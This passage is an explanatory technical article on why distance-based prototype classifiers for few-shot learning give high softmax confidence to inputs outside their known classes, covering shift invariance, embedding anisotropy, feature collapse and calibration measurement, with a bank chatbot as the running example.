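# Overconfidence of distance-based prototype classifiers on unseen inputs

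## What a prototype classifier computes and what its confidence should mean

Few-shot classification sorts inputs into classes using only a few labelled examples per class. A prototype classifier is one of the simplest methods for this. It uses a neural network, called the encoder, to turn each input into a vector called an embedding. It averages the embeddings of each class's examples to get that class's prototype, then gives a new input the label of the nearest prototype. Adding a class only requires averaging the embeddings of its examples, with no retraining.

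Along with the label, the classifier returns a confidence score, which is either the input's closeness to the winning prototype or a probability computed from that closeness. Other software uses this score to decide whether to act on the label, ask again or pass the case to a person. The score is often high for inputs that belong to none of the classes. This is a form of overconfidence, meaning confidence higher than the share of labels that are correct at that confidence level.

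Chatbots run into this problem daily, since few users know exactly what a given chatbot can do. Intent recognition is the step at which a chatbot matches a request to one of the actions it supports, called intents. In *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019) collected 23,700 short requests, of which 1,200 match none of the dataset's 150 intents. "Move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" is a request for a transfer, which is one of the intents, while "How are my sports teams doing" matches none of them.

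### One episode, step by step

Suppose a bank's chatbot supports five intents (transfer money, check a balance, report a lost card, pay a bill, look up rewards) and its builder has written five example requests for each. Researchers call this a 5-way 5-shot task. In general, an N-way K-shot task has N classes and K examples per class. The 25 examples form the support set, and each request the chatbot must classify is a query.

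The encoder $f$ first embeds all 25 examples. The prototype of class $k$ is the mean over its support examples $S_k$:

$$c_k = \frac{1}{|S_k|}\sum_{x_i \in S_k} f(x_i)$$

Next the encoder embeds the query $x$, and the classifier computes a similarity score $s_k$ between the query and each prototype. Two scores are common, the negative squared Euclidean distance and the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

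$$s_k = -\lVert f(x) - c_k\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad s_k = \frac{f(x)\cdot c_k}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert c_k\rVert}$$

The softmax then turns the five scores into five class probabilities. It exponentiates each score and divides by the sum:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

Here $\tau$ is the temperature, which divides all scores before the softmax and equals 1 in the original method. The softmax confidence is the largest of the five probabilities.

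Suppose the squared distances from the transfer request to the five prototypes are 2, 5, 6, 6 and 7. Negating and exponentiating them gives about 0.135, 0.0067, 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.0009, which add up to 0.148. The transfer prototype contributes 0.135 of that sum, so the softmax confidence is 0.91.

Training repeats this exercise thousands of times on other classes. The training program draws some classes at random from a large labelled collection, takes a few examples of each as a support set, and holds back others as queries whose labels it has on file. One such draw is an episode. The loss for a query with true class $y$ is the negative logarithm of $p(y \mid x)$, which for squared distances works out as

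$$\lVert f(x)-c_y\rVert^2 + \log\sum_j \exp\left(-\lVert f(x)-c_j\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term falls as the query moves towards its own prototype, and the second falls as the query moves away from the prototypes in general. Gradient descent adjusts only the encoder, because the prototypes have no parameters of their own.

*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (Huisman, van Rijn and Plaat, 2020) gives two rules for such episodes. The classes used for training, validation and testing must not overlap, so that a test measures how well the method learns new classes. The true label of every query must also appear in the support set, so the loss is never computed on a query whose class is missing from that set.

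### Where the method comes from, and its Gaussian reading

Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017) introduced and named the method in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a standard set of small photographs, their network labelled 68.2% of queries correctly, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. They preferred squared Euclidean distance to cosine. They also trained on episodes with more classes than the test episodes (20 rather than 5 here), guessing that harder episodes would force the network to make finer distinctions.

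They also gave the softmax a statistical reading, and any claim that its output is a real probability has to lean on something like it. With squared Euclidean distance, $\exp(-\lVert f(x)-c_k\rVert^2)$ is, up to a constant, the density of a spherical Gaussian centred on the prototype: a round cloud of points, equally wide in every direction and equally wide for every class. Suppose the embeddings of each class really do form such a cloud, and that all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then yields exactly the softmax formula, and $p(k\mid x)$ is the true probability that the query came from class $k$, given that it came from one of the five. (The same expression is also equivalent to a linear classifier, which matters far from the prototypes.)

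Each of those conditions can fail. Customers may ask for their balance a hundred times as often as they report a lost card, the training loss doesn't guarantee round clouds, and five examples give only a rough estimate of a cloud's centre. Snell and colleagues tried learning a separate variance per dimension for each class and saw no gain, which they took as a sign that the encoder is flexible enough without it. That result is reasonable evidence about accuracy but weak evidence about confidence, because a classifier can rank the most probable class first every time and still report 0.91 where 0.7 would have been correct.

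Later work changed how the encoder is trained more than how the prototypes are used. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, found that training in episodes wastes data. Splitting a batch into support examples and queries discards the distances within each group. Using all pairs in a typical batch raises the number of useful comparisons by more than 150%. Encoders trained without episodes did better on several benchmarks. At test time, comparing queries with class means still worked best of the three options tested.

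Papers from the autumn of 2026 start from a pretrained encoder. *Query-Conditioned Prototype Adaptation for Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) keeps its image encoder frozen and uses the prototypical network, with one fixed mean per class, as a baseline. *RepICL* (2026) includes a similar nearest-mean classifier among its baselines. *Cross-polarization pairing for label-free few-shot thin-section classification* (2026), which is about recognising rock types under the microscope, fine-tunes only the last stage of its encoder and scores queries by cosine with a temperature of 0.1. The formulas above are therefore still in use, often with cosine in place of distance.

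### Two questions and one number

The chatbot's builder wants to know which of the five intents a request is nearest to and whether it belongs to any of them. The softmax formula directly addresses only the first question, because its five probabilities always add up to one, leaving no probability for "none of these".

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish label uncertainty, which is doubt about which known label is correct, from out-of-distribution uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input comes from the known classes. In their example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an airplane as one or the other if the picture contains a feature that separates the two animals. They write about ordinary classifiers, but the distinction also applies to prototype classifiers.

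An input can also belong to the known classes and still get low confidence. For example, a photograph that shows several known objects produces high label uncertainty. When Li and colleagues compared such photographs with pictures of unknown classes, the uncertainty scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC here is the chance that a random known-class query scores higher than a random input from outside, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the bank example, "pay my card from my savings" could match two intents and may well get a low softmax confidence. A rule that rejects low-confidence queries would reject it, although the chatbot could have asked one follow-up question and then handled either intent.

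A classifier that reliably chooses the right class for known-class queries can still be poor at deciding which queries to accept. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* (Berti, Pasquale and Natale, 2026) defines choosing the class and accepting or rejecting the query as two formal tasks, and measures both on video in 5-way episodes. One model, STRM, scores a clip by its negative distance to each class. On NTURGBD, a dataset of human actions, it chose the right class for 95.1% of known-class queries. When it accepted every query with a softmax confidence above 0.5, it made the right accept-or-reject decision 50.9% of the time, which is about chance because half the queries were unknown.

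The AUROC in the experiment that produced the 50.9% was 0.75, so known-class queries tended to get higher confidence, and a cut-off other than 0.5 would have separated the groups better. The worst failure came from taking the printed probability at face value. A second model, SAFSAR, which thresholds the raw cosine instead, got 81.5% of these decisions right on the same data. Berti and colleagues also found that the two abilities rise and fall together across datasets, with correlations from 0.84 to 0.99. This suggests that a better encoder helps with both questions, although answering one still doesn't answer the other. The correlations rest on five datasets, some of them simply easier than others.

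Text classifiers had the same gap early on. In the 2019 tests by Larson and colleagues, classifiers built on the language model BERT assigned at least 96% of supported requests to the right intent in most settings, while the best system of any kind caught 66% of the unsupported ones. Some builders now use separate components to choose among known intents and to detect unsupported requests. In *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*, Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) use an intent classifier that handles tens of thousands of interactions a day to choose among the known intents. A separate score measures how poorly the embeddings of the training requests can reconstruct the embedding of the new one. If the score exceeds a threshold, a large language model either picks one of the top three intents or declares the request out of scope.

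### What calibration requires

A confidence is useful to the builder if it matches how often the classifier is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it in terms of a hundred predictions, each made with confidence 0.8: about 80 should be correct. Write $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence. Perfect calibration is then

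$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad\text{for all } p \in [0,1]$$

This condition concerns only the winning class. A stricter version would require every entry of the probability vector to be calibrated, including the 0.05 for "pay a bill" as well as the 0.91 for "transfer". *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) uses the weaker condition because it is more practical, and most work on the subject uses it too. Real classifiers meet the weaker condition only approximately, and the size of the error is usually assessed with reliability diagrams and the expected calibration error.

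A cosine of 0.9 is not a confidence in this sense. It means that two vectors point in nearly the same direction, and how often such closeness goes with a right answer has to be measured separately. The same cosine can also mean different things with different encoders. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared six text encoders with human ratings of sentence similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Sentence pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 under one encoder and 0.189 under another. People rated about a quarter of all the pairs 0.8 or higher, while a cosine threshold of 0.8 accepted 17.5% of the pairs with one encoder and 84.5% with another.

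The six encoders ranked the pairs about equally well, so the order of the scores was informative even where their values were not. For each encoder, Tacheny fits an increasing curve that converts cosines into human ratings, and the conversion remains accurate on new pairs from the same benchmark. He notes that even the converted score estimates how similar people would find two texts, not the probability that an answer based on the match is correct.

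Applying a softmax does not fix this by itself. Suppose a query has a cosine of 0.9 to the nearest of five prototypes, and the temperature is 0.1, as in the rock study. If the other four cosines are all 0.5, the softmax confidence is 0.93. If they are 0.85, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.75, it is 0.39. With the first set of cosines and a temperature of 1, it is 0.27. The query embedding and its nearest prototype are the same in all three cases. Each value has the form of a probability, but whether it is calibrated depends on how often the classifier is right when it produces that value.

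### Three kinds of new input

How often a classifier is correct depends on the population of inputs it is measured on. Guo and colleagues define calibration over a joint distribution of inputs and labels, and their methods for correcting confidence assume that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. A deployed chatbot receives at least three kinds of request, and calibration on one kind guarantees little about the others.

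Some requests are new queries from a known class, such as rewordings of "move 100 dollars from my savings to my checking" that resemble the support examples. The definition applies to these without change.

Other inputs are corrupted. "mvoe 100 dolars form savings" is still a request for a transfer despite the typos, and a bad microphone or a blurred camera corrupts speech or images in a similar way. Li and colleagues call this covariate shift, a change in the input that preserves the label. A right answer still exists, so rejecting every corrupted query would be a mistake. Ideally, the classifier still finds that answer, and where its accuracy drops, its confidence should drop by as much.

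The remaining requests come from outside the support set. For "how are my sports teams doing", all five labels are wrong, and the only good response is to reject the request. This is called semantic shift, and such a request is an unseen input. "Unseen" is relative to the support set. A pretrained encoder may have been trained on plenty of text about sports, which is one reason to hope that its embeddings can separate such a request from supported ones. Some unseen inputs are harder to detect than others. Another unsupported request from Larson and colleagues, "create a contact labeled mom", looks much like the supported "send a text to mom saying i'm on my way".

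Mixing up the last two kinds makes test results hard to interpret. Tan, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-Domain Detection for Low-Resource Text Classification Tasks*, tested a plain prototypical network on product reviews, with the classes "positive" and "negative" and with reviews from other product categories as the inputs to reject. It mislabelled only 7.3% of known-class queries. Its equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the share of inputs wrongly accepted equals the share wrongly rejected, was 46.5%, close to guessing. But a positive review of a phone app is still a positive review, so some of the counted failures are arguably cases where the classifier handled a covariate shift well. A more informative test for chatbot builders used real chatbot requests, where people had marked the unsupported ones by hand ("My birthday is coming!", sent to a service that schedules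 meetings and dentist's appointments). The equal error rate there was 26.9%, which is still high.

Unseen inputs make a calibrated classifier overconfident, because every answer it gives to them is wrong. Suppose the bank's classifier is perfectly calibrated on known-class queries, so that 90% of its answers at confidence 0.9 are right. If a share $u$ of the requests that receive confidence 0.9 are unseen inputs, the share of right answers at that confidence falls to $0.9(1-u)$. If one in three of those requests is an unseen input, only 60% of the answers are right.

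## Why the score stays high for inputs outside the classes

Many unseen inputs receive high confidence, so a confidence threshold does not catch them. Either of the classifier's two steps can be the cause. The encoder may place an unseen input close to a prototype, which makes the similarity score high. Or the encoder may correctly place it far from every prototype, and the softmax may still return a value near 1 because it only compares the scores with one another. Faults in the encoder are harder to repair, since no later formula can recover information that the embedding has lost.

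### Embeddings crowded into a cone

Trained encoders crowd their embeddings into a small part of the space, so even unrelated inputs can have a high cosine. Researchers call this anisotropy, or the cone effect. If embeddings pointed equally often in every direction, two unrelated inputs would have a cosine near 0, and a cosine of 0.5 would be strong evidence that two inputs were related. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) measured anisotropy in three language models by drawing words at random and averaging the cosines between their embeddings. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

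Image encoders behave much the same way. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, embedded 5,000 photographs and their captions and computed the cosine between every pair of embeddings from the same encoder. The average was 0.56 for a ResNet, a standard image network. It was 0.47 for the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, and 0.51 for the text half. Every pair had a positive cosine in all three encoders.

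Liang and colleagues found the cone even in networks that had never been trained, so it can form without the uneven word frequencies in training text that were commonly used to explain it in language models. The cone was narrower in the untrained networks, and pairs of embeddings from a ResNet with random weights had an average cosine of 0.99. It also remained when the inputs were random noise. The non-linear functions between the layers mattered most. A small random network without them showed little crowding, while one with two layers and sigmoid functions reached an average cosine of 0.99.

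They also proved a theorem about one such layer. Take two vectors $u$ and $v$ whose lengths have the ratio $r$, and pass both through a wide layer with random weights and biases, followed by a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With high probability their cosine rises, provided that

$$\cos(u,v) < \frac{2}{r + 1/r}$$

For vectors of equal length, the right-hand side is 1, so nearly every pair satisfies the condition, and each further layer narrows the cone. The theorem explains how the cone arises with random weights, but not why so much of it remains after training.

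Narrow subject matter may make the crowding worse. Restrepo et al. (2026), in *On the Cone Effect and Modality Gap in Medical Vision-Language Embeddings*, argue that medical images vary less than everyday photographs, so their embeddings should occupy a smaller region. The same reasoning would apply to a chatbot that receives almost nothing but short questions about money.

Averaging examples into a prototype raises the cosines further. Suppose all embeddings have length 1, two unrelated inputs have a cosine of 0.56, and two examples of the same class have a cosine of 0.7. The mean of five such examples is shorter than 1, because their individual differences partly cancel:

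$$\lVert c_k\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1 + 4\times 0.7}{5}} \approx 0.87$$

The cosine between an unrelated input and this prototype is then 0.56/0.87, or 0.64. The cosine for a known-class query also rises, from 0.70 to 0.80.

However, *IsoScore* (2021) points out that the average cosine depends heavily on the mean of the embeddings. Subtracting that mean from every embedding brings the average cosine close to 0, no matter how the points are spread around it. A common offset doesn't affect a classifier that uses Euclidean distance, since moving every embedding by the same vector leaves all distances unchanged. The cone therefore helps explain why raw cosines are high and why Tacheny found that the same cosine means different things with different encoders, but it does not by itself explain a high softmax confidence.

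### Unfamiliar inputs mapped onto known regions

The problem is more serious when the encoder gives an unseen input the same embedding as a known-class query. This is called feature collapse, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes how it happens. A network trained only to tell classes apart can discard most of its input and keep the few features that separate those classes. If the discarded part was what made an unseen input different, its embedding lands among the known ones. In the bank example, an encoder might recognise reports of lost cards by little more than the words "lost" and "card". "My birthday card got lost in the post" would then land on the prototype for lost cards, and every score computed from the embedding would be the same as for a typical report.

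*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests for feature collapse, in which the encoder gives unseen inputs the same embeddings as known ones. Inputs with the same embedding have the same distance to every class centre and the same estimated density, which measures how thickly known embeddings are packed around a point. If collapse occurs, the density histograms for known and unseen inputs must therefore overlap. They overlapped for an encoder trained in the ordinary way and separated when the training also regularised the feature space. Separate histograms rule out collapse, but overlap doesn't prove it, because two different embeddings can have the same density.

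A toy experiment in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) isolates the encoder's effect more cleanly. The data are points in a plane that form two interlocking crescents, one for each class. An ordinary softmax classifier was certain everywhere except along the boundary between the classes. The softmax layer was then replaced with a Gaussian process, a model that becomes less certain away from its training points. With a plain feed-forward encoder, the new classifier was still certain far from the crescents. With an encoder that had residual connections and a limit on how much each layer could stretch distances, it was certain near the training data and uncertain elsewhere. Both versions used a Gaussian process, so the difference came from the encoder.

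Prototypical networks trained on photographs lose information in a similar way. Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020), in *CrossTransformers*, call this loss supervision collapse. They trained a prototypical network on 712 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and held back another 130. They pooled 130 images from each of the 842 classes and searched the pool for the nine nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 images from the held-back classes.

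Only 5% of the neighbours belonged to the same class as the image they were matched with. For 55.3% of the images, two or more neighbours came from the same wrong training class. A bassoon landed among letter openers, a knot among gila monsters and other reptiles, and a screw among buckeye nuts. Doersch and colleagues suggest that the network had learned patterns that group each training class tightly, and that it places a new object showing one of those patterns in the same group. If a support set later included letter openers, a bassoon could land very close to their prototype.

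Changing the training task reduced the problem, which supports this explanation. Doersch and colleagues treated every image as its own class in half of the training episodes, so the encoder had to keep the details that distinguish one image from another. The share of images with two or more neighbours from one wrong training class fell from 55.3% to 43.3%, and the share with at least one correct neighbour rose from 34.1% to 48.8%. *Supervised Momentum Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot Classification* (2021) repeated the test with another training method and reduced the first share from 55.3% to 39%, which is still high.

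### Inputs that resemble the known classes

Some unseen inputs land near a prototype because they are similar to a known class. For example, "create a contact labeled mom" is similar to requests to text mom. In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on distances to prototypes struggle with these inputs, since such methods can only reject inputs that lie away from the prototypes.

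In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) trained an ordinary image classifier on handwritten digits and recorded its average softmax confidence on digits and on four kinds of images without digits. They used AUROC to compare the digits with each of the other groups.

| Images | Average softmax confidence | AUROC |
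|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (known classes) | 0.99 | – |
| Handwritten letters | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Items of clothing | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Photographs in grey | 0.49 | 0.996 |
| Smoothed noise | 0.46 | 0.998 |

Confidence falls as the images look less like digits. Part of the high confidence on letters may not be a flaw in the network, since people can't always tell a handwritten O from a zero either.

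How similar an input looks to the training images does not reliably predict how confident a network will be. Hein and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its average confidence was 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a related set with other classes, and 0.83 on smoothed noise. A builder who tests only with plausible-looking unseen inputs could miss overconfidence on inputs like noise.

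### What closed-set episodes leave unpenalised

Ordinary episodes give the encoder no reason to avoid any of this. Since episodes contain no unseen inputs, the loss never penalises one for landing too close to a prototype. The loss also ignores absolute distance on the queries it does include. Written in terms of the similarity scores, the loss for a query with true class $y$ is

$$\log\sum_j \exp(s_j - s_y)$$

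The loss depends only on the differences between a query's squared distances to the prototypes, so adding 20 to all five distances leaves it unchanged. Training therefore rewards the encoder for placing a query closer to its own class's prototype than to the others, but doesn't require the query to be close to it. Episodes use different classes, and together they constrain the encoder more than any one does, but no episode rewards a low score when the right class is missing.

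Doersch and colleagues found an extreme case with their benchmark, which builds each episode from similar classes, such as several insects or several cars. A network trained only on such episodes never has to tell an insect from a car, so it could give both the same embedding without increasing the loss. When the researchers looked up nearest neighbours across episodes, the results were close to random even for images from the training classes. They then drew each episode's classes from all of ImageNet and replaced batch normalisation, which lets images in the same batch influence one another's embeddings. The neighbours improved substantially, but because both changes were made together, it is unclear how much each contributed. Even with both changes, the neighbours were still poor for images from held-back classes.

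Hein and colleagues tested the effect of a missing penalty more directly, again with ordinary classifiers. They filled half of each training batch with noise images and penalised the network for any confidence on them. The CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on noise fell from 0.83 to 0.10, the value for ten equally likely classes, while its test error stayed at 8.87%. The network had been confident about noise largely because nothing in its training discouraged it. The penalty also lowered confidence on house numbers, which were not used in training, from 0.80 to 0.33. Confidence on CIFAR-100 photographs, which resemble the known classes, barely changed, going from 0.764 to 0.761.

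### How the softmax loses the distance

Now suppose the encoder has done its job and placed an unseen input far from all the prototypes. Writing $z$ for the query's embedding $f(x)$, Snell and colleagues expand the squared distance as follows:

$$-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2 = -\lVert z\rVert^2 + 2\,c_k\cdot z - \lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

The first term on the right is the query's own squared length. It is the same for every class, so it multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax by the same factor and cancels. The remaining score is

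$$w_k\cdot z + b_k, \qquad w_k = 2c_k,\quad b_k = -\lVert c_k\rVert^2$$

which is an ordinary linear classifier. Snell and colleagues used this to ask whether the method is flexible enough, and concluded that the encoder supplies all the non-linearity required. For confidence on unseen inputs, the term that cancels is the important one, because without it the scores no longer say how far away the query is.

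The cancellation is one instance of a general property called shift invariance. Adding any constant $a$ to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{s_k + a}}{\sum_j e^{s_j + a}} = \frac{e^a e^{s_k}}{e^a\sum_j e^{s_j}} = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

The bank's transfer request, with squared distances of 2, 5, 6, 6 and 7, gets a softmax confidence of 0.91. A request with squared distances of 22, 25, 26, 26 and 27 also gets 0.91, although it is more than three times as far from the nearest prototype.

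In a high-dimensional space, it is easy to find points that are far from every prototype but still get high confidence. Snell and colleagues' encoder for small photographs produces embeddings with 1,600 dimensions, and the differences between five prototypes span at most four of them. With squared distance, a query can move any distance in the other 1,596 directions without changing its softmax confidence.

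Papers still point out shift invariance as a source of overconfidence. Zong, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Unknowns*, whose subject is choosing which images people should label when some belong to unknown classes, compare the scores 0, 5, 0, 0 with the scores −5, 0, −5, −5. Every score in the second set is 5 lower, so the evidence for the winning class is much weaker, yet both sets give it a softmax confidence of 0.98. (The paper prints 0.88.)

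Part-prototype models, which compare patches of an image with learned typical parts such as a bird's beak, may have the same problem. In *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers*, Nauta and Seifert (2023) predicted that most of these models would be overconfident on unfamiliar images, partly because the softmax rescales the scores to add up to one even when the raw scores are low. They left this prediction for others to test. One model in their review arranges its parts in a decision tree, and an image that contains none of the parts ends up in the leftmost leaf and gets the class stored there.

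### Two prototypes on a line

A small example makes the effect visible. Place one prototype at −1 and the other at +1, and let the query be a single number $z$. The squared distances differ by $(z+1)^2 - (z-1)^2 = 4z$, so the probability of the class at +1 is

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4z}}$$

A query on the prototype, at $z = 1$, gets a softmax confidence of 0.982. A query at $z = 10$ is nine units beyond the prototype and outside both classes, but its confidence is higher, differing from 1 by only about $4 \times 10^{-18}$.

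If the score is the plain distance instead of its square, the two distances differ by exactly 2 at every point from $z = 1$ onwards. The confidence therefore stays at $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or about 0.881, instead of growing with $z$, and is the same at $z = 10$ as at $z = 1$.

Adding a second dimension shows that distance from the prototypes is not what decides the outcome. Put the prototypes at (−1, 0) and (1, 0):

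| Query | Distance to nearest prototype | Confidence, squared distance | Confidence, plain distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.982 | 0.881 |
| (10, 0) | 9 | almost exactly 1 | 0.881 |
| (1, 10) | 10 | 0.982 | 0.549 |
| (0, 10) | 10.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The last query is equally far from both prototypes and gets 0.5, the lowest confidence possible with two classes. The three distant queries are about equally remote, but with squared distance their confidence ranges from 0.5 to almost 1 depending only on direction. An unseen input can therefore get low confidence just because it happens to fall near the boundary between classes. With plain distance, the confidence of a query that moves away in a straight line settles at a value that depends on its direction, 0.881 along the axis and 0.5 at right angles to it.

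Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, use the same picture to motivate a remedy that makes confidence fall with distance. They put the query on the line through two prototypes and conclude that the classifier is equally confident however far out the query lies. Their definition of the softmax uses squared distance, but that conclusion holds only for plain distance. If $D$ is the distance between the prototypes and the query is at $\mu_1 + c(\mu_2-\mu_1)$, squared distance gives

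$$p(1\mid z) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-(1-2c)D^2\right)}$$

This value still depends on $c$, and it approaches 1 as $c$ becomes more negative and the query moves out beyond the first prototype. The error makes their criticism too mild.

### Five classes compared by cosine

Cosine keeps scores between −1 and 1, so they can't grow without limit. The softmax still discards their overall level. Take five classes and multiply each cosine by a scale of 10, which is the same as a temperature of 0.1. Suppose a known-class query has a cosine of 0.9 with its own prototype and 0.6 with each of the other four. Suppose an unseen input has a cosine of 0.5 with the nearest prototype and 0.2 with each of the others. In both cases the winner leads by 0.3, or by 3 after scaling, and the softmax confidence is

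$$\frac{1}{1 + 4e^{-3}} \approx 0.83$$

A threshold on the raw cosine, such as 0.7, would accept the first query and reject the second. No threshold on the softmax confidence can do that. If the cone of a crowded encoder lifts the unseen input's cosines to 0.8 and 0.5, its softmax confidence remains 0.83, but its raw cosine is now much closer to that of the known-class query. The softmax removes this common lift, but it also removes any information about unfamiliarity that the overall level of the scores might have carried.

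### Far from the training data

Hein and colleagues proved a general version of what happens at $z = 10$. Their theorem covers networks built from linear layers (convolutions included), ReLU functions and pooling. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region every class score is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Since there are only finitely many regions and each is convex, the scaled input eventually enters one region and never leaves it. From then on the score of class $k$ is

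$$s_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\, v_k\cdot x + a_k$$

As $\alpha$ grows, the gap between the score of the class with the largest $v_k\cdot x$ and the other scores grows in proportion, so that class's softmax confidence tends to 1. This holds for almost every $x$, as long as no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the same region. Dividing the scores by a fixed temperature slows the rise in confidence but does not change the limit.

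The theorem applies to prototypical networks that use squared distance, fixed prototypes and a ReLU encoder. The scores that remain after cancellation are linear in the embedding, and the embedding is piecewise linear in the input, so the scores are piecewise linear in the input too. With cosine similarity, the direction of the embedding converges as $\alpha$ grows, and the confidence tends to a fixed value that need not be 1. The theorem does not cover the transformers used in most current text encoders, because they are not piecewise linear.

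A distance-based classifier doesn't have to stay confident far from its training examples. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose class scores are weighted sums of terms like $\exp(-\gamma\lVert x - x_l\rVert^2)$, one for each training example $x_l$. Far from all examples, every term shrinks toward zero, so the scores become nearly equal and each of $K$ classes gets a probability close to $1/K$. In the one-dimensional example, replacing the score $-d^2$ with $\exp(-d^2)$ gives a softmax confidence of 0.73 at $z = 1$ and 0.5 at $z = 10$. Prototypical networks use the negative distance as the score, and the gap between two such scores doesn't vanish far from the prototypes.

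The theorem's practical importance is open to dispute because it requires inputs that can grow without limit, whereas pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues tested the effect of this limit by scaling up noise images until the network was 99.9% confident, then clipping the pixels back into the valid range. On each of the four datasets, at least 98.7% of the clipped images still received more than 95% confidence. These images are valid inputs, although a camera is unlikely to produce such high-contrast noise.

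Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) object in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* that pictures in one or two dimensions exaggerate the danger. In such pictures, one would naturally make an outlier by magnifying a training point, but magnifying an image of a digit only brightens its pixels, and it is still a digit. They also argue that a deep network filters for the features of its training classes. An unfamiliar image contains few of those features, or contains them in odd combinations, so its embedding tends to be shorter and less aligned with any one class. Both effects usually lower the softmax confidence.

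To test the idea, they trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 by 9 black-and-white pixels and fed it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns that received the highest confidence all contained digit-like strokes. This result is only partly reassuring for a prototype classifier. Short embeddings lower the confidence under squared distance when the prototypes lie evenly around the origin. Cosine ignores the length of an embedding, so only the odd combinations can lower the confidence there.

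### The density that the softmax divides out

A defender of the original method can point to its Gaussian reading, which does contain a measure of how familiar an input is, namely the density of all the class clouds together. For equally common classes, and up to a constant factor, that density is

$$p(z) \propto \sum_k \exp\left(-\lVert z - c_k\rVert^2\right)$$

This is correct, and the sum is also the denominator of the softmax. Bayes' rule calculates the probability of a class by dividing the density of that class's cloud by the total density of all the clouds, so the probability depends only on the ratio of these densities, not on how large they are. The sum is 0.148 for the transfer request and about 0.0000000003 for the request whose squared distances are all 20 larger, but the softmax confidence is 0.91 for both.

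Keeping the sum would restore the lost distance. It is less clear that the sum would measure familiarity well, because shifts that greatly change the density can leave the training loss unchanged. The density also does not help against feature collapse, because an unseen input that is mapped onto a prototype has a high density.

### How much each step contributes

Pearce and colleagues estimated how much each of the two causes contributes in ordinary classifiers. They trained a ResNet on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unseen inputs. They ranked images by the entropy of the softmax output, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes, and got an average AUROC of 0.884. Ranking them by a density fitted to the embeddings gave 0.926. They attributed the gain of 0.042 to faults of the softmax, and the remaining shortfall of 0.074 from a perfect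 score to unseen inputs whose embeddings overlap with known ones.

The encoder was therefore the larger problem on average, but the balance varied widely. The softmax accounted for 0.097 and overlap for 0.015 when the known classes were items of clothing, compared with 0.020 and 0.175 for the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The split depends on the fitted density being accurate, since any error in it counts as overlap. The softmax share also includes the effect of ambiguous known-class images, which deserve low confidence.

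The results were different when Pearce and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet. They fine-tuned it on one of five image sets (satellite images, cancer scans, pets, flowers or bean leaves) and used the other four as unseen inputs. The average AUROC was 0.995 with softmax confidence and 1.000 with the density. This is encouraging for builders who start from a pretrained encoder, as most now do, but telling a pet from a satellite image is easy. Pearce and colleagues caution that softmax confidence may do worse on unseen inputs that are more similar to the training data. They also estimated the density from full training sets, whereas the bank's chatbot has only five examples per intent for judging how wide a class is.

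## Measuring calibration on queries from the known classes

Checking calibration requires labelled queries that were not used to train the encoder or build the prototypes. The test compares the classifier's confidence on these queries with how often it was right.

### From episodes to a reliability diagram

Researchers usually proceed as follows:

1. Draw an episode from classes that the encoder did not meet in training, and classify its queries.
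2. For each query, record the softmax confidence and whether the answer was right.
3. Repeat this for hundreds or thousands of episodes.
4. Sort the queries into bins by confidence, for example ten bins of width 0.1.
5. In each bin, compute the mean confidence and the accuracy, which is the share of right answers.

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of each bin against its mean confidence. If the classifier is calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal, apart from chance variation. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence. The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ queries,

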